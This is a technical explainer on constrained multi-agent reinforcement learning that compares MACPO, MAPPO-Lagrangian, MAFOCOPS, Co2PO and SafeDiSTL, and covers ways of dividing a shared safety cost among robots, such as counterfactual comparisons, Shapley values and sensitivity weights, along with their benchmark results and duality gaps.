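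Averaging the divergence over states also allows large changes in rare situations, which may be the dangerous ones. Suppose encounters in the aisle make up 1% of the states that two robots visit, and each robot enters in 10% of those encounters. Suppose also that collisions add to the cost but don't reduce the reward. One update could raise each robot's probability of entering from 10% to 60%. The divergence in an encounter is then 0.55, but the average over all states is only 0.0055, which is under the cap.

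The cost predictions would not detect this either. MACPO reweights the recorded runs in each robot's reward estimate to reflect earlier updates. If the first robot's new policy takes a recorded action 20% more often, that sample counts 1.2 times as much in the second robot's reward estimate. The cost estimate has no such correction, so each robot multiplies its own new 60% by the other's old 10% and predicts collisions in 6% of encounters, when the true figure is 36%. If the limit were 10%, both updates would be accepted. The next round of runs would probably reveal the excess and lead to a recovery step, but until then the robots' policies would exceed the limit.

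Sampling also adds errors. A round of training on the walking robots used 16,000 steps, or sixteen full episodes, so most rounds would miss a crash that happens in one episode out of a hundred. According to *SafeDiSTL*, practical MACPO updates cannot guarantee the limit on every run because of sampling error, local approximations and line searches that stop after a fixed number of attempts. The idealised algorithm could not guarantee that either, because its limits apply to expected totals.

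### MAPPO-Lagrangian

The second method drops the constrained problem and puts a price on cost instead. Each agent has a multiplier $\lambda^h$ for each of its own costs. The agents still update in turn, and agent $h$ uses the combined advantage

$$w^{h}A(s,\mathbf{a})-\lambda^{h}A^{h}_{c}(s,a^{h}),$$

where $w^h$ is the weight that reflects the updates of the agents before it.

To keep the policy from moving too far, MAPPO-Lagrangian borrows clipping from the single-agent method PPO. Let $\rho$ be the new probability of a recorded action divided by its old probability, and write $\tilde A$ for the combined advantage. The agent maximises the average of

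$$\min\big(\rho\,\tilde A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\tilde A\big).$$

The clip operation limits the ratio to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. At $\epsilon=0.2$, raising a good action's probability above 1.2 times its old value brings no further gain. Clipping removes the need for the matrix $H$, which has 100 million entries for a network of 10,000 parameters.

In each round, the algorithm makes a fixed number of passes over the data (five in the experiments of Gu and colleagues), updating the policy and then the multipliers in each pass. Unlike MACPO, it never rejects an update for having too high a predicted cost. If the multiplier is too low, the agent goes over its limit. Gu and colleagues call this soft enforcement and describe MACPO's enforcement as hard, though practical MACPO is hard only with respect to its own estimates. In their paper's abstract,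 they credit both methods with guarantees at every iteration, but in their 2022 review of the field, they say that MAPPO-Lagrangian "does not guarantee hard constraints for safety".

Researchers disagree about how much the multipliers' initial values matter. According to the review, adjusting the multipliers makes the method insensitive to these values. But Zhao, Yang and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2023), found that the method's performance depended heavily on them and had to tune them for each type of task.

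Their experience is plausible given the published settings, a starting multiplier of 0.78 and a step size of 0.001. The update also scales the excess cost by $1-\gamma$, so an excess of 20 adds only about 0.0002 to the multiplier per step, and raising the multiplier by 1 would take about 5,000 steps. Even with a better step size, multipliers can fail when agents choose independently, because of the duality gap.

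### Costs that one agent imposes on another

In the model behind both methods, agent $i$'s immediate cost, $c^i(s,a^i)$, depends only on the state and the agent's own action, so calculating the predicted change $L^i_c$ requires only that agent's new policy. If the cost depended on two robots' simultaneous actions, predicting it would require both robots' new policies.

The restriction is milder than it looks, because a designer can assign the cost of a collision one step later, when the collision has become part of the state. The paper's test tasks meet the restriction only if their costs are interpreted this way. In one task, the cost depends on where a robot's torso is after the robot moves, which all the agents controlling its limbs help determine.

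Agents still affect one another's costs through the state, so a robot can exceed its limit without changing its policy. Suppose robot A earns the team 1 point per trip by parking across a side aisle. A's cost stays the same, but robot B now has to use a crowded aisle, which raises B's expected cost from 20 to 27, above its limit of 25.

The idealised algorithm guards against this, because B's slack of 5 caps A's step. In the practical versions, A's update contains no term for B's cost. B has to bring its cost down alone in the following rounds, perhaps by driving slowly, which loses the team 5 points and leaves it 4 points worse off than before A moved. Sequential updates may not reverse this loss. If A clears the aisle while B still drives slowly, the team loses another point, so A estimates that staying put is better. If B speeds up while the aisle is blocked, it exceeds its limit.

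MAPPO-Lagrangian has this problem because it leaves out part of the Lagrangian. With a separate limit for each agent, the full version would charge agent $i$ for its effect on everyone's cost:

$$A(s,a^{i})-\sum_{k=1}^{n}\lambda^{k}A^{k}_{c}(s,a^{i})$$

$A^k_c(s,a^i)$ is the effect of agent $i$'s action on agent $k$'s future cost. MAPPO-Lagrangian keeps only the term with $k=i$. With the full sum and a multiplier of 2 for B, A would lose $2\times7=14$ points and gain 1 by blocking the aisle, so it would leave the aisle clear. But the full sum needs an estimate for every pair of agents, including each agent paired with itself, so twenty robots would need 400 estimates.

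The omission makes no difference if all agents receive the same cost, because each agent's cost then already reflects the harm to the others. It matters most when separate machines have separate limits, which is the case the constrained Markov game was meant to describe.

The theorem relies on the full state, but these agents act on observations. If all corners look alike to an agent, it cannot slow down only at those that hide another robot, so the update that the theorem selects may not exist for it.

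### The original experiments and later tests

Gu and colleagues built two sets of test tasks, because no public ones existed for teams with cost limits. Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo uses the MuJoCo physics simulator, and two to six agents each control some of the joints of one walking robot. In some tasks the robot incurs a cost of 1 at each step when it is less than 1.8 metres from a wall or has fallen over. In others it incurs the cost when it is within 9 metres of a moving bomb. Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite uses robot arms. In its main task, two arms fit a peg into a hole and incur a cost if the peg comes too close to an unsafe area.

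Gu and colleagues compared MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian with three methods that ignore cost, MAPPO, IPPO and HAPPO, on five random seeds each. The cost limits for the walking robots were strict, from 0.2 to 5 in the main tasks, with episodes of 1,000 steps. Both constrained methods started with unsafe policies but soon brought costs to about zero, while the other three went far over the limits. MACPO's costs fell steadily, but MAPPO-Lagrangian's could stay too high early in training, which Gu and colleagues attributed to the small number of passes per round.

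MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward than MACPO. On the four-legged robot, it even earned more than MAPPO, perhaps because a robot that avoids toppling over also walks further. Neither method earned more than HAPPO on any task.

These results showed in 2021 that teams could learn under cost limits in continuous control. They are weaker evidence of which part of the methods was responsible, because no baseline took cost into account, even through a fixed penalty. The tasks also left out the hardest case, in which an agent can keep its own cost low by shifting costs onto another. That couldn't happen here because all the agents on a walking robot share one body, and the cost depends on that body's position.

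In their paper, Gu and colleagues report that both MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian learned to respect a limit of 10 in a harder walking task, set in a corridor with folded walls. On the web page for their code, however, they label a demonstration of MAPPO-Lagrangian in this corridor unsafe and one of MACPO safe. Because the limit applies to an average, a single run cannot show whether a method meets it.

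In later tests, MACPO was cautious but not always safe. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) describes it as strong at rejecting violations but overly conservative. Patel and Truong retested both methods in 2026 with a cost limit of 25 and three seeds. The table shows the average cost per episode at the end of training and includes MAPPO, which ignores cost, for comparison.

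| Task | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner, 2 agents | 0.5 | 1.1 | 667 |
| Four-legged robot, 2 agents | 0.5 | 1.4 | 286 |
| Four-legged robot, 4 agents | 1.5 | 1.5 | 342 |
| Two-legged runner, 6 agents | 25.3 | 2.2 | 806 |
| Navigation, level 1 | 76 | 56 | 78 |
| Navigation, level 2 | 59 | 76 | 83 |

In the first four tasks, as in the original ones, the agents move parts of one body. Both methods greatly reduced costs on these tasks, although MACPO finished slightly above the limit with six agents. MACPO also earned only a third to two thirds of MAPPO-Lagrangian's reward. On most of these tasks, both methods' costs were less than a tenth of the limit, which suggests that they gave up reward unnecessarily.

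In the navigation tasks, agents move through a shared space with hazards. Both methods ended with costs more than twice the limit and exceeded it in every evaluation episode. MACPO's average reward was also slightly below zero, which caution cannot explain because its costs were so high. Patel and Truong point to the fixed training budget and to coordination with delayed effects, such as giving way early to prevent a later conflict. Longer training might have helped, but success in tasks where agents control one shared body was still a poor predictor of success here. MACPO also did badly in *SafeDiSTL*'s tests with shared costs.

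### Simpler updates and added messages

Zhao and colleagues blamed many of MACPO's infeasible updates on errors from its linear and quadratic approximations. The recovery steps that follow these updates waste samples, and working with the matrix $H$ takes a lot of computation. Their method, MAFOCOPS, keeps the sequential scheme but splits each update into two parts.

First it works out what the best new policy would be if the agent could set every probability freely. With a multiplier $\lambda$ and a second number $\tau$ that controls how far the policy moves, the answer is

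$$\pi^{*}(a|s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{A(s,a)-\lambda A_{c}(s,a)}{\tau}\Big).$$

The action in the earlier example gains 3 points of reward and adds half a unit of cost. With $\tau=2$, its probability is multiplied by $e^{0.5}\approx1.65$ at a multiplier of 4 and by $e^{-0.5}\approx0.61$ at a multiplier of 8, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

In the second part, MAFOCOPS trains the agent's network to match this target, using only gradients. It ignores sampled states where the policy has already moved too far, which helps prevent large changes in rare situations. It also stops a round early if the average divergence exceeds the cap.

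MAFOCOPS takes its own shortcuts by keeping $\tau$ fixed instead of solving for it and adjusting the multiplier only by the measured excess, without the predicted effect of the new policy. Zhao and colleagues use a tighter inequality in the cost bound, which halves the coefficient. In the earlier example, this raises the permitted divergence from about 0.00013 to 0.00025, which is still far too small for useful steps.

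The tests of MAFOCOPS used five seeds and the same walking robots, with looser limits of 25 to 50. All three constrained methods met the limits, and MAFOCOPS had the best overall reward. MACPO's performance dropped on a task with six agents, while MAFOCOPS held up better. In simulated tasks with robot hands, MAPPO-Lagrangian took longer to get within its limit. Since the benchmarks returned only one cost per agent, these tests did not show how MAFOCOPS handles several limits at once.

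More recent successors change what agents can learn from one another. *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (Du, Gou and Cai, 2025) combines constrained updates for agents that observe locally with a network that passes messages between them. Co2PO, Patel and Truong's blackboard method, adds a trained warning signal to a multiplier method. Each agent learns to predict from its own observation whether its cost will exceed a threshold within the next eight steps. This prediction triggers the agent's messages, and each agent can read up to three messages from others.

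On the four tasks in which the agents share a body, Co2PO's final costs averaged between 9 and 15, within the limit of 25, and its best feasible policies earned about 7% more reward than MAPPO-Lagrangian's. But 29% to 45% of Co2PO's evaluation episodes exceeded the limit, compared with none of MAPPO-Lagrangian's. Co2PO's percentages may include episodes from early in training.

The messages themselves mainly increased reward. When Patel and Truong removed the blackboard in two of these tasks, the agents still met the limit but earned about 7% less reward. When they instead stopped training the risk predictor, the four-agent robot's cost rose from 11 to 28. In the two navigation tasks with hazards, the full method did no better than its predecessors, with final costs of 79 and 71.

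## Dividing a shared cost among the agents that caused it

MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian assume that each agent has its own cost, but some costs are shared by the whole team. Suppose three robots carry one large load through the warehouse and the load hits an obstacle. The environment returns a single cost for the collision, and that number does not show which robot should have moved differently.

*SafeDiSTL* uses this case to show how assigning the cost equally can fail. To get around the obstacle, one robot has to push the load sideways while the other two keep pushing it forward. Equal assignment discourages the two useful pushes as much as the one that needs to change. All three robots may then hold back, leaving the load stuck in front of the obstacle.

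Kushwaha and colleagues suggest penalizing each agent for how much it raises the team's risk. This is easy if every unsafe event involves only one agent, because the team's cost is then a sum of separate costs, $c=\sum_i c_i(s,a_i)$. When robots push a load together, the effect of one robot's push depends on how the others push at the same moment, so the cost can't be written as such a sum.

### Causing, preventing and paying

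The usual test for causation is whether the outcome would have occurred without the action. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, call this the but-for test and note that it often conflicts with intuition. For example, if two robots push the load into the obstacle and either push would have been enough, neither push counts as a cause under this test.

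More elaborate definitions can fail when one agent reacts to another. In an example that Triantafyllou and colleagues discuss, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only after seeing this. A standard definition counts the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival because the poison would have killed the victim without it, even though the assassin would not have added the poison without the antidote. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that accounts for what each agent knew when it acted. In a simulated card game, the largest total change in the players' degrees of responsibility from correcting such errors ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the rule for assigning responsibility.

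An agent may be able to prevent a cost it didn't cause. For example, a robot standing idle beside the load may be the only one in a position to push it clear of the obstacle. The ability to prevent a cost also depends on information, since a robot that can't see the obstacle doesn't know when to push.

A charge in training is meant to change an agent's behaviour, so it can be useful when the agent doesn't deserve it. Even a deserved charge can't teach the idle robot to push at the right moment if its observations are the same whether or not an obstacle is ahead. The charges don't have to add up to the cost, because the algorithm can compare the undivided cost with the limit, but they do if the aim is to split a repair bill after an accident.

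### Equal charges

Charging every agent the same amount requires no information beyond the cost, and on average it gives each agent the right signal. Each agent draws its action separately, so the effects of the other agents' choices average out over many runs of the same situation, and the effect of its own choice remains. With enough runs, the robot that should push sideways would learn that doing so lowers the cost, and the other two would learn that their forward pushes are harmless once that robot pushes sideways.

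When each agent learns from the full shared cost, the other agents' choices add noise that makes the effect of its own choices hard to detect. Suppose each of twenty robots randomly adds 1 to the shared cost or subtracts 1. A robot's own choice then accounts for only 5% of the variation in that cost. The robots may learn to stop moving, which is an easy way to avoid collisions, long before they have enough data to average out the noise. Ling, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained multiagent reinforcement learning for large agent population*, found that standard multiplier methods perform poorly in large teams because they do not identify the agents that contribute most to a violation.

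### Asking what one agent could have done

A less noisy rule compares what happened with what would have happened if one agent had acted differently. COMA, a 2018 method for rewards, makes this comparison with a central critic. Applied to costs, its formula would be

$$A^{i}_{c}(s,\mathbf{a})=Q_{c}(s,\mathbf{a})-\sum_{a'}\pi^{i}(a'|o^{i})\,Q_{c}\big(s,(\mathbf{a}^{-i},a')\big),$$

where $Q_c$ is the expected future cost of a joint action and $\mathbf{a}^{-i}$ is the list of the other agents' actions. The sum is the cost that the team could expect if agent $i$ drew a new action and everyone else kept theirs. A positive result means that the agent's action was costlier than its usual choice.

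The comparison depends on how accurately the critic estimates the cost of joint actions that the team may never have tried. With continuous actions, such as a steering angle, the algorithm also needs a way to choose the alternative actions to compare. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) draws them from recorded experience. On a simulated highway with seven vehicles and two obstacles, vehicles trained with this method had a collision rate of 9.1%, compared with 42.3% for COMA. But the method divides credit for reward and does not impose a cost limit.

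*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) applies a counterfactual comparison to harm. In one example, several warehouse robots carry large shelves through a narrow corridor at the same time and block it for human workers. No robot would do harm alone, but they incur a joint penalty. The paper's algorithm, RECON, calculates how far each robot could have reduced that penalty. In this calculation, it varies only features that matter to the harm, such as the size of the shelf a robot carries, and keeps the robot's location fixed.

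With $R$ as the current penalty, $R^{*}$ as the largest possible penalty and $R_i^{\min}$ as the lowest that robot $i$ could have achieved, RECON divides $R$ in proportion to

$$b_i=\tfrac12\big(R^{*}+\epsilon+R-R_i^{\min}\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. The term $R^{*}$ prevents negative charges, but it also moves the result towards equal shares. Suppose the penalty is 6, which is also the maximum, and only robot A could have avoided it. A's score is then 6 and the scores of B and C are 3 each, so A pays 3 and the other two pay 1.5 each for something they could not have prevented. If the penalty were 1 and the maximum still 6, A would pay 0.37 and the others about 0.32 each.

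RECON still worked well in a small test with two real robots. The rate of side effects was 10%, compared with 40% for robots that ignored side effects and 39% for a simpler counterfactual rule. In simulation, updating the policies of only half the robots reduced the penalty considerably. But RECON puts the task first and reduces harm only where doing so sacrifices little or no reward, whereas a cost limit takes priority over reward. It also assumes that no robot's actions affect another's movement, so it doesn't apply to robots carrying a shared load.

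### Shapley values

Counterfactual comparisons that change one agent's actions at a time can assign too much or too little cost in total. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) point out both problems in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. If any one of three robots could have prevented a collision with a cost of 6, this method assigns 6 to each, for a total of 18. If preventing it would have taken two robots, changing one robot's actions makes no difference, so the method assigns nothing to any of them.

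The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this by considering groups. It takes the robots in some order and lets each in turn switch to the safest behaviour available. It records how much the cost falls at each switch and then averages over all possible orders. If $C(S)$ is the cost when the agents in group $S$ behave as safely as they can and the others act as they did, agent $i$ pays

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\,\not\ni\, i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[C(S)-C(S\cup\{i\})\big].$$

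The table shows the charges for robots A, B and C when the collision has a cost of 6 and safe behaviour by every robot would have reduced that cost to zero.

| Who could have prevented the collision | Changing one robot at a time | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Any one robot | 6, 6, 6 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Any two robots, but none alone | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| A alone, or B and C together | 6, 0, 0 | 4, 1, 1 |

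In the last row, A's switch prevents the collision in the four orders where A does not come last, so A's share is four sixths of the cost.

The charges set by the Shapley value always add up to the avoidable cost. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that it is the only rule with this property that also treats equal contributors equally and never lowers an agent's charge when its marginal contributions grow. But an agent can be charged more for improving the result. Suppose robots A and B carry a load towards an obstacle that they can pass only on the left. A steers left and B steers right, for a cost of 6. The cost would have been 0 if both had steered left and 5 if both had steered right. The Shapley value charges A 0.5 and B 5.5.

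Now suppose A brakes instead. The impact is softer and costs 5, but even if B steered left, the load would still clip the obstacle at a cost of 4. A's charge rises to 2, although braking lowered the team's cost, because the rule charges A for blocking the best joint solution. That may be reasonable after an accident, but during training, while B still steers right, the rule penalises the action that reduces the damage. Triantafyllou and colleagues devised a rule that avoids this flaw but leaves part of the total cost unassigned.

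Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, used Shapley values to analyse past traffic accidents. For each step of a recorded accident, they calculated the probability of a violation if some of the vehicles had chosen the safest action while the rest did what they actually did. They assumed that all vehicles behaved safely after that step, which isolates the effect of that step's actions. They tested the method on simulated versions of three accidents from a US road safety agency.

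The calculation requires a model of the environment, a safe policy and a result for every group of agents. Twenty robots form about a million groups, and the calculation repeats at every step, so Niu and colleagues use shortcuts, such as first picking out the agents likely to bear some responsibility. Their safe policy can also use the full state, so an agent may be held responsible for missing a danger it could not see.

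In training, researchers have mainly used rules of this kind to divide rewards. *Stable and Efficient Shapley Value-Based Reward Reallocation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shares a reward among autonomous vehicles. *Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses the nucleolus, another concept from game theory.

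### Using the structure of the problem

Some methods avoid most of this calculation by assuming that agents affect one another in a simple way. Ling and colleagues consider large populations in which only the number and types of agents matter, not their identities. Congestion in a strait, for instance, may depend on how many ships enter it, not which ones. Ships in the same place that take the same action are then interchangeable, so an algorithm needs to calculate one share of the cost for each combination of place and action instead of one for each ship. Ling and colleagues tested their "fictitious" multi-agent method on maritime traffic and vehicle routing, and report that it controlled violations effectively with less training data than earlier methods needed. Counts are not enough for robots moving a shared load, because the load's path depends on where each robot stands and which way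 it pushes.

*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) divides the cost among pairs of agents. The cost of a collision between two robots is assigned to that pair, and the pair's cost estimate depends on both robots' actions, so the cost doesn't need to be split further. The same two networks, one for reward and one for cost, serve all 45 pairs in a team of ten. The agents exchange messages to find a joint action that scores well across all pairs. The convergence proof requires that costs add up over pairs and that each agent's movement depends only on its own state and action, but neither condition holds for robots carrying a load together.

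An algorithm can also leave the cost undivided and coordinate the updates instead. IsCPO, a 2023 method that *SafeDiSTL* describes, updates agents one at a time in random order and passes information along so that later agents account for the effect of earlier updates on the shared cost. Practical MACPO lacks this correction for costs, which is why both robots in the earlier aisle example could raise their chance of entering to 60%. If collisions were limited to 10% of encounters and the second robot's update accounted for the first one's new policy, the second robot could enter in at most about 17% of encounters. The robot that updates first would get most of the allowance, and only the random order would even this out.

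*DeCOM* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) limits the team's average cost without dividing it among the agents. Each agent picks a base action, shares it with its neighbours, and then adds a small correction that depends on their base actions. The base policy learns to raise the reward. The correction learns to reduce whichever cost most exceeds its limit, by following the gradient of a cost critic with respect to the agent's own action. Because the gradient has a direction, it indicates how the agent should change its action as well as how much it contributes to the cost. The approach needs an accurate critic, continuous actions and a working communication channel between neighbours. Yang and colleagues tested it with up to 500 agents.

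The table lists what each rule needs to know and where researchers have applied it to costs.

| Rule | Information needed | Applied to costs by |
|---|---|---|
| Equal charges | The team's cost | Many multiplier methods, in training |
| Counterfactual comparison | The cost if one agent had acted differently | Rustagi and Saisubramanian, in planning |
| Shapley value | The cost for every group of agents | Niu and colleagues, after accidents |
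| Group counts | How many agents take each action in each place | Ling and colleagues, in training |
| Costs of pairs | A separate cost for each pair | Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, in training |
| Sequential updates | How earlier agents changed their policies | IsCPO, in training |
| Gradient of a cost critic | A critic that is accurate for small changes in action | Yang and colleagues, in training |
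| Gradient sensitivity | A model of the environment with usable derivatives | *SafeDiSTL*, in training |

### How SafeDiSTL divides a cost

Hongrui Zheng, Aditya Singh and Rahul Mangharam developed SafeDiSTL in 2026 for cases such as the shared load. The designer writes the team's requirement, such as "the load never touches an obstacle", in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time. The requirement gives each episode a margin, which here is the load's smallest clearance from any obstacle at any step. The margin is negative if the load overlaps an obstacle.

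The cost of an episode is its worst violation. Let $v_t$ be the size of the violation after step $t$, or zero if there is none. The algorithm tracks the largest violation so far and charges only for increases:

$$m_t=\max(m_{t-1},v_t),\qquad \Delta_t=m_t-m_{t-1}$$

If the violation goes from 0 to 0.4, then to 1.0, back to 0.7 and up again to 1.0, the increments are 0.4, 0.6, 0 and 0. They add up to 1.0, the worst violation of the episode. Costs are not discounted, so a late collision counts as much as an early one.

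To divide an increment, SafeDiSTL measures how strongly each agent's action at that step affects the episode's margin $\rho$:

$$z_{i,t}=\left\|\frac{\partial(-\tilde\rho)}{\partial a_{i,t}}\right\|$$

A differentiable simulator makes this possible by tracing how a small change in one robot's force affects the rest of the recorded episode, with all other recorded actions fixed. The exact margin usually depends on one moment of closest approach, so the formula uses a smoothed version $\tilde\rho$ that also depends on other near misses.

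Each agent's weight is its sensitivity divided by the sum of all $N$ agents' sensitivities, and its charge is

$$\tilde c_{i,t}=N\,\Delta_t\,\frac{z_{i,t}}{\sum_{j}z_{j,t}}.$$

Suppose an increment is 0.6 and three robots have sensitivities of 3, 1 and 0. Their weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and multiplying these by $3\times0.6=1.8$ gives charges of 1.35, 0.45 and 0. The factor $N$, here the 3 robots, makes the average charge equal to the increment. If all sensitivities are zero, the agents share the increment equally.

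Each agent learns from the shared reward and its own charges. A cost critic estimates the agent's future charges from that agent's observation and the worst violation so far. The agent then updates its policy using the combined advantage $A-\lambda A^{i}_{c}$.

All agents share one multiplier, which the algorithm updates from the undivided cost. With $\hat C$ as the average worst violation over recent episodes and $\beta$ as the step size,

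$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\beta\,\frac{\hat C-d}{d},$$

within a range from zero to a fixed maximum. This keeps errors in the division from changing what counts as exceeding the limit. In the example above, an update based on the first robot's charge would treat the cost as more than twice its true size, and one based on the third robot's charge would treat it as zero. Limits that apply to a single robot have their own critics and multipliers, so a robot that owes nothing for the load still has to respect them.

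### A robot that pulls the load away

The sensitivity measures the size of an agent's influence but not its direction. Suppose three robots grip the load, and each unit of net force towards the obstacle adds 0.3 to the violation. Robot A pushes towards the obstacle with a force of 3, B pulls away from it with a force of 1, and C applies no force. The net force is 2, so the increment is 0.6. Changing any robot's force by one unit would change the violation by 0.3, so all three have the same sensitivity and each is assigned 0.6. B is assigned as much as A, even though the increment would have been 0.9 without B's pull.

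B may not learn from this charge to stop pulling, because learning depends on how the charge compares with B's usual charge in that situation. B can lower its charge by pulling harder, which shrinks the increment, but also by giving up its influence. If B lets go of the load, the increment rises to 0.9, B's sensitivity falls to zero, and A and C are charged 1.35 each while B is charged nothing. A robot that sets the load moving and lets go just before the impact is also charged nothing, because the rule divides each increment according to the agents' influence at that step. The charges therefore encourage such behaviour, although the shared reward may discourage it.

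More force towards the obstacle increases the violation no matter which robot applies it, so keeping the sign of the derivative would not be enough to tell A from B. Multiplying each derivative by the robot's force would separate them, making A responsible for $+0.9$, B for $-0.3$ and C for 0, which add up to 0.6. QPD, a 2020 method for dividing rewards, uses a related technique called integrated gradients.

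Zheng and colleagues list the missing direction as a limitation. They also warn that even when the agents' shares add up to the total cost, the resulting learning signal can differ, on average, from the true gradient of the shared cost. Charging each agent the same amount gives a noisy signal but avoids this bias.

The method also depends on the simulator's derivatives, which may be hard to obtain when objects touch and slide. Zheng and colleagues suggest estimating them by changing each action slightly and rerunning the simulation. For three robots that each choose a two-part force at each of 500 steps, that would take about 3,000 extra simulations per episode.

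### The transport test

In the first of three tests, three robots pushed a square package around one to three obstacles. An episode counted as a violation if the package ever came within 2 centimetres of an obstacle. Each robot's observation included the positions and velocities of the package and the other robots, and the positions of all obstacles, so the test barely limited what each robot could see.

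Zheng and colleagues trained each method with six random seeds. They also tested a version of SafeDiSTL that divided the same cost equally among the robots. The table shows the percentage of episodes without a violation and the percentage in which the package also reached its goal.

| Method | No violation, 1 obstacle | Safe delivery, 1 obstacle | No violation, 3 obstacles | Safe delivery, 3 obstacles |
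|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO (ignores cost) | 10.4 | 8.8 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| MACPO | 9.1 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.4 | 7.0 | 21.2 | 2.2 |
| Equal charges | 74.4 | 0.2 | 62.2 | 0.0 |
| SafeDiSTL | 82.0 | 35.6 | 17.4 | 3.5 |

With one obstacle, SafeDiSTL had by far the most safe deliveries. The version that assigns every robot the same cost avoided violations almost as often but delivered the package in only 0.5% of episodes, much as expected from the deadlock example. This comparison is the best evidence that dividing the cost helps, because the two versions differ only in how they assign cost to the robots.

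With two obstacles, SafeDiSTL had no violation in 55.4% of episodes, compared with 22.8% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. With three, MAPPO-Lagrangian did better by about 4 points, which is small compared with SafeDiSTL's standard deviation of 12 points across seeds. The gap between SafeDiSTL and equal charges is much larger. In the hardest setting, dividing the cost reduced the share of episodes without a violation from 62% to 17% and added very few safe deliveries.

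The comparison with MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian is harder to interpret, because the score counts episodes without any violation and none of the methods was trained directly on that score. SafeDiSTL limits the average worst violation, while the other two limit a total that grows at every step of a violation. If the package overlaps an obstacle's safety margin by 1 centimetre for 100 steps, the violation counts as 1 centimetre under SafeDiSTL and 100 under the other methods, before any discounting.

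The scores also depend on the numerical cost limits. A team allowed an average worst violation of 1 centimetre can commit a small violation in every episode, scoring 0%, and still stay within its limit. Zheng and colleagues write that they specified the other methods' cost limits with each test, but their test descriptions omit the numbers, and they do not give SafeDiSTL's own limit either. Readers therefore cannot tell whether MACPO exceeded its limit in the transport test or met a loose one. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian also trained a separate network for each robot, whereas SafeDiSTL and the version with equal charges trained one network on all the robots' experience.

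### Navigation and traffic

In the second test, four agents had to pass through gaps in two barriers and gather at a destination while staying connected, meaning that links of at most 3.325 metres joined all four, directly or through other agents. SafeDiSTL's agents stayed connected throughout 54.7% of episodes, slightly fewer than the 56.6% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. But SafeDiSTL's agents more often reached the destination without losing connection, in 43.9% of episodes compared with 32.8% for MAPPO-Lagrangian and 4.4% for MACPO.

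When every agent was assigned the same cost, the team managed this in only 2.6% of episodes. When Zheng and colleagues also replaced the running maximum with a cost at every step, the agents stayed connected in 90% of episodes but reached the destination while connected in only 12%. The choice of cost therefore affected the results at least as much as the rule for dividing it.

The third test simulated a road network in which six outer regions sent traffic through a central one. Each agent decided how many vehicles to let into the centre, which was supposed to hold no more than about 8,786. The table gives each method's results as a percentage of MAPPO's.

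| Method | Completed trips | Time above the central limit |
|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 47.6 | 0.0 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 42.5 | 0.9 |
| Equal charges | 78.6 | 0.5 |
| SafeDiSTL | 71.4 | 0.3 |

SafeDiSTL completed 50% more trips than MACPO and 68% more than MAPPO-Lagrangian. But dividing the cost equally led to even more completed trips, with only slightly more time above the limit, so dividing it by sensitivity cannot explain the improvement. This may be unsurprising, because a vehicle adds one to the central count whichever region admits it.

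The way the algorithm adjusted the multiplier mattered far more here than how it divided the cost. When Zheng and colleagues kept equal charges but switched from fixed steps to Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, the central region spent as much time above the limit as it did under MAPPO, which ignores cost.

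## Why multipliers can fail when agents choose independently

In the traffic test, a poorly adjusted multiplier left the central region as crowded as a method that ignores cost did. On some problems, even the best multipliers cannot lead independent agents to the best feasible policy. The duality gap measures this failure as the difference between the value computed with the best multipliers and the best value that any feasible policy reaches. The gap is zero with one agent, but it can be large with several, even if all see the full state.

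### Why one agent has no gap

For given multipliers, one per limit, the Lagrangian is a policy's reward minus the price of its excess costs:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\sum_k\lambda_k\,\big(J_{c,k}(\pi)-d_k\big)$$

A feasible policy has no excess, so its Lagrangian is at least as high as its reward. The highest Lagrangian that any policy reaches is therefore an upper bound on the best feasible reward, whatever the multipliers. Multiplier methods in effect search for the multipliers that make this bound as low as possible, and the gap is what remains:

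$$\Delta=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\max_{\pi}L(\pi,\lambda)\;-\max_{\pi\ \text{feasible}}J(\pi)$$

In the earlier example with one robot, the fast route earned 10 points with one scrape, the slow route earned 6 with none, and the limit was 0.25 scrapes. The bound is the larger of $10-0.75\lambda$ and $6+0.25\lambda$. It is lowest at $\lambda=4$, where both equal 7, which is also what the best feasible policy earns.

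The gap closes because a single agent can mix its policies. If it chooses between two policies by tossing a weighted coin before each trip, its expected reward and costs are weighted averages of theirs. On a chart of cost against reward, the agent can therefore reach every point on the line between any two policies, so the set of reachable points is convex. A multiplier corresponds to the slope of a straight line resting on top of that set, and because the set is convex, every point on its upper edge lies on such a line.

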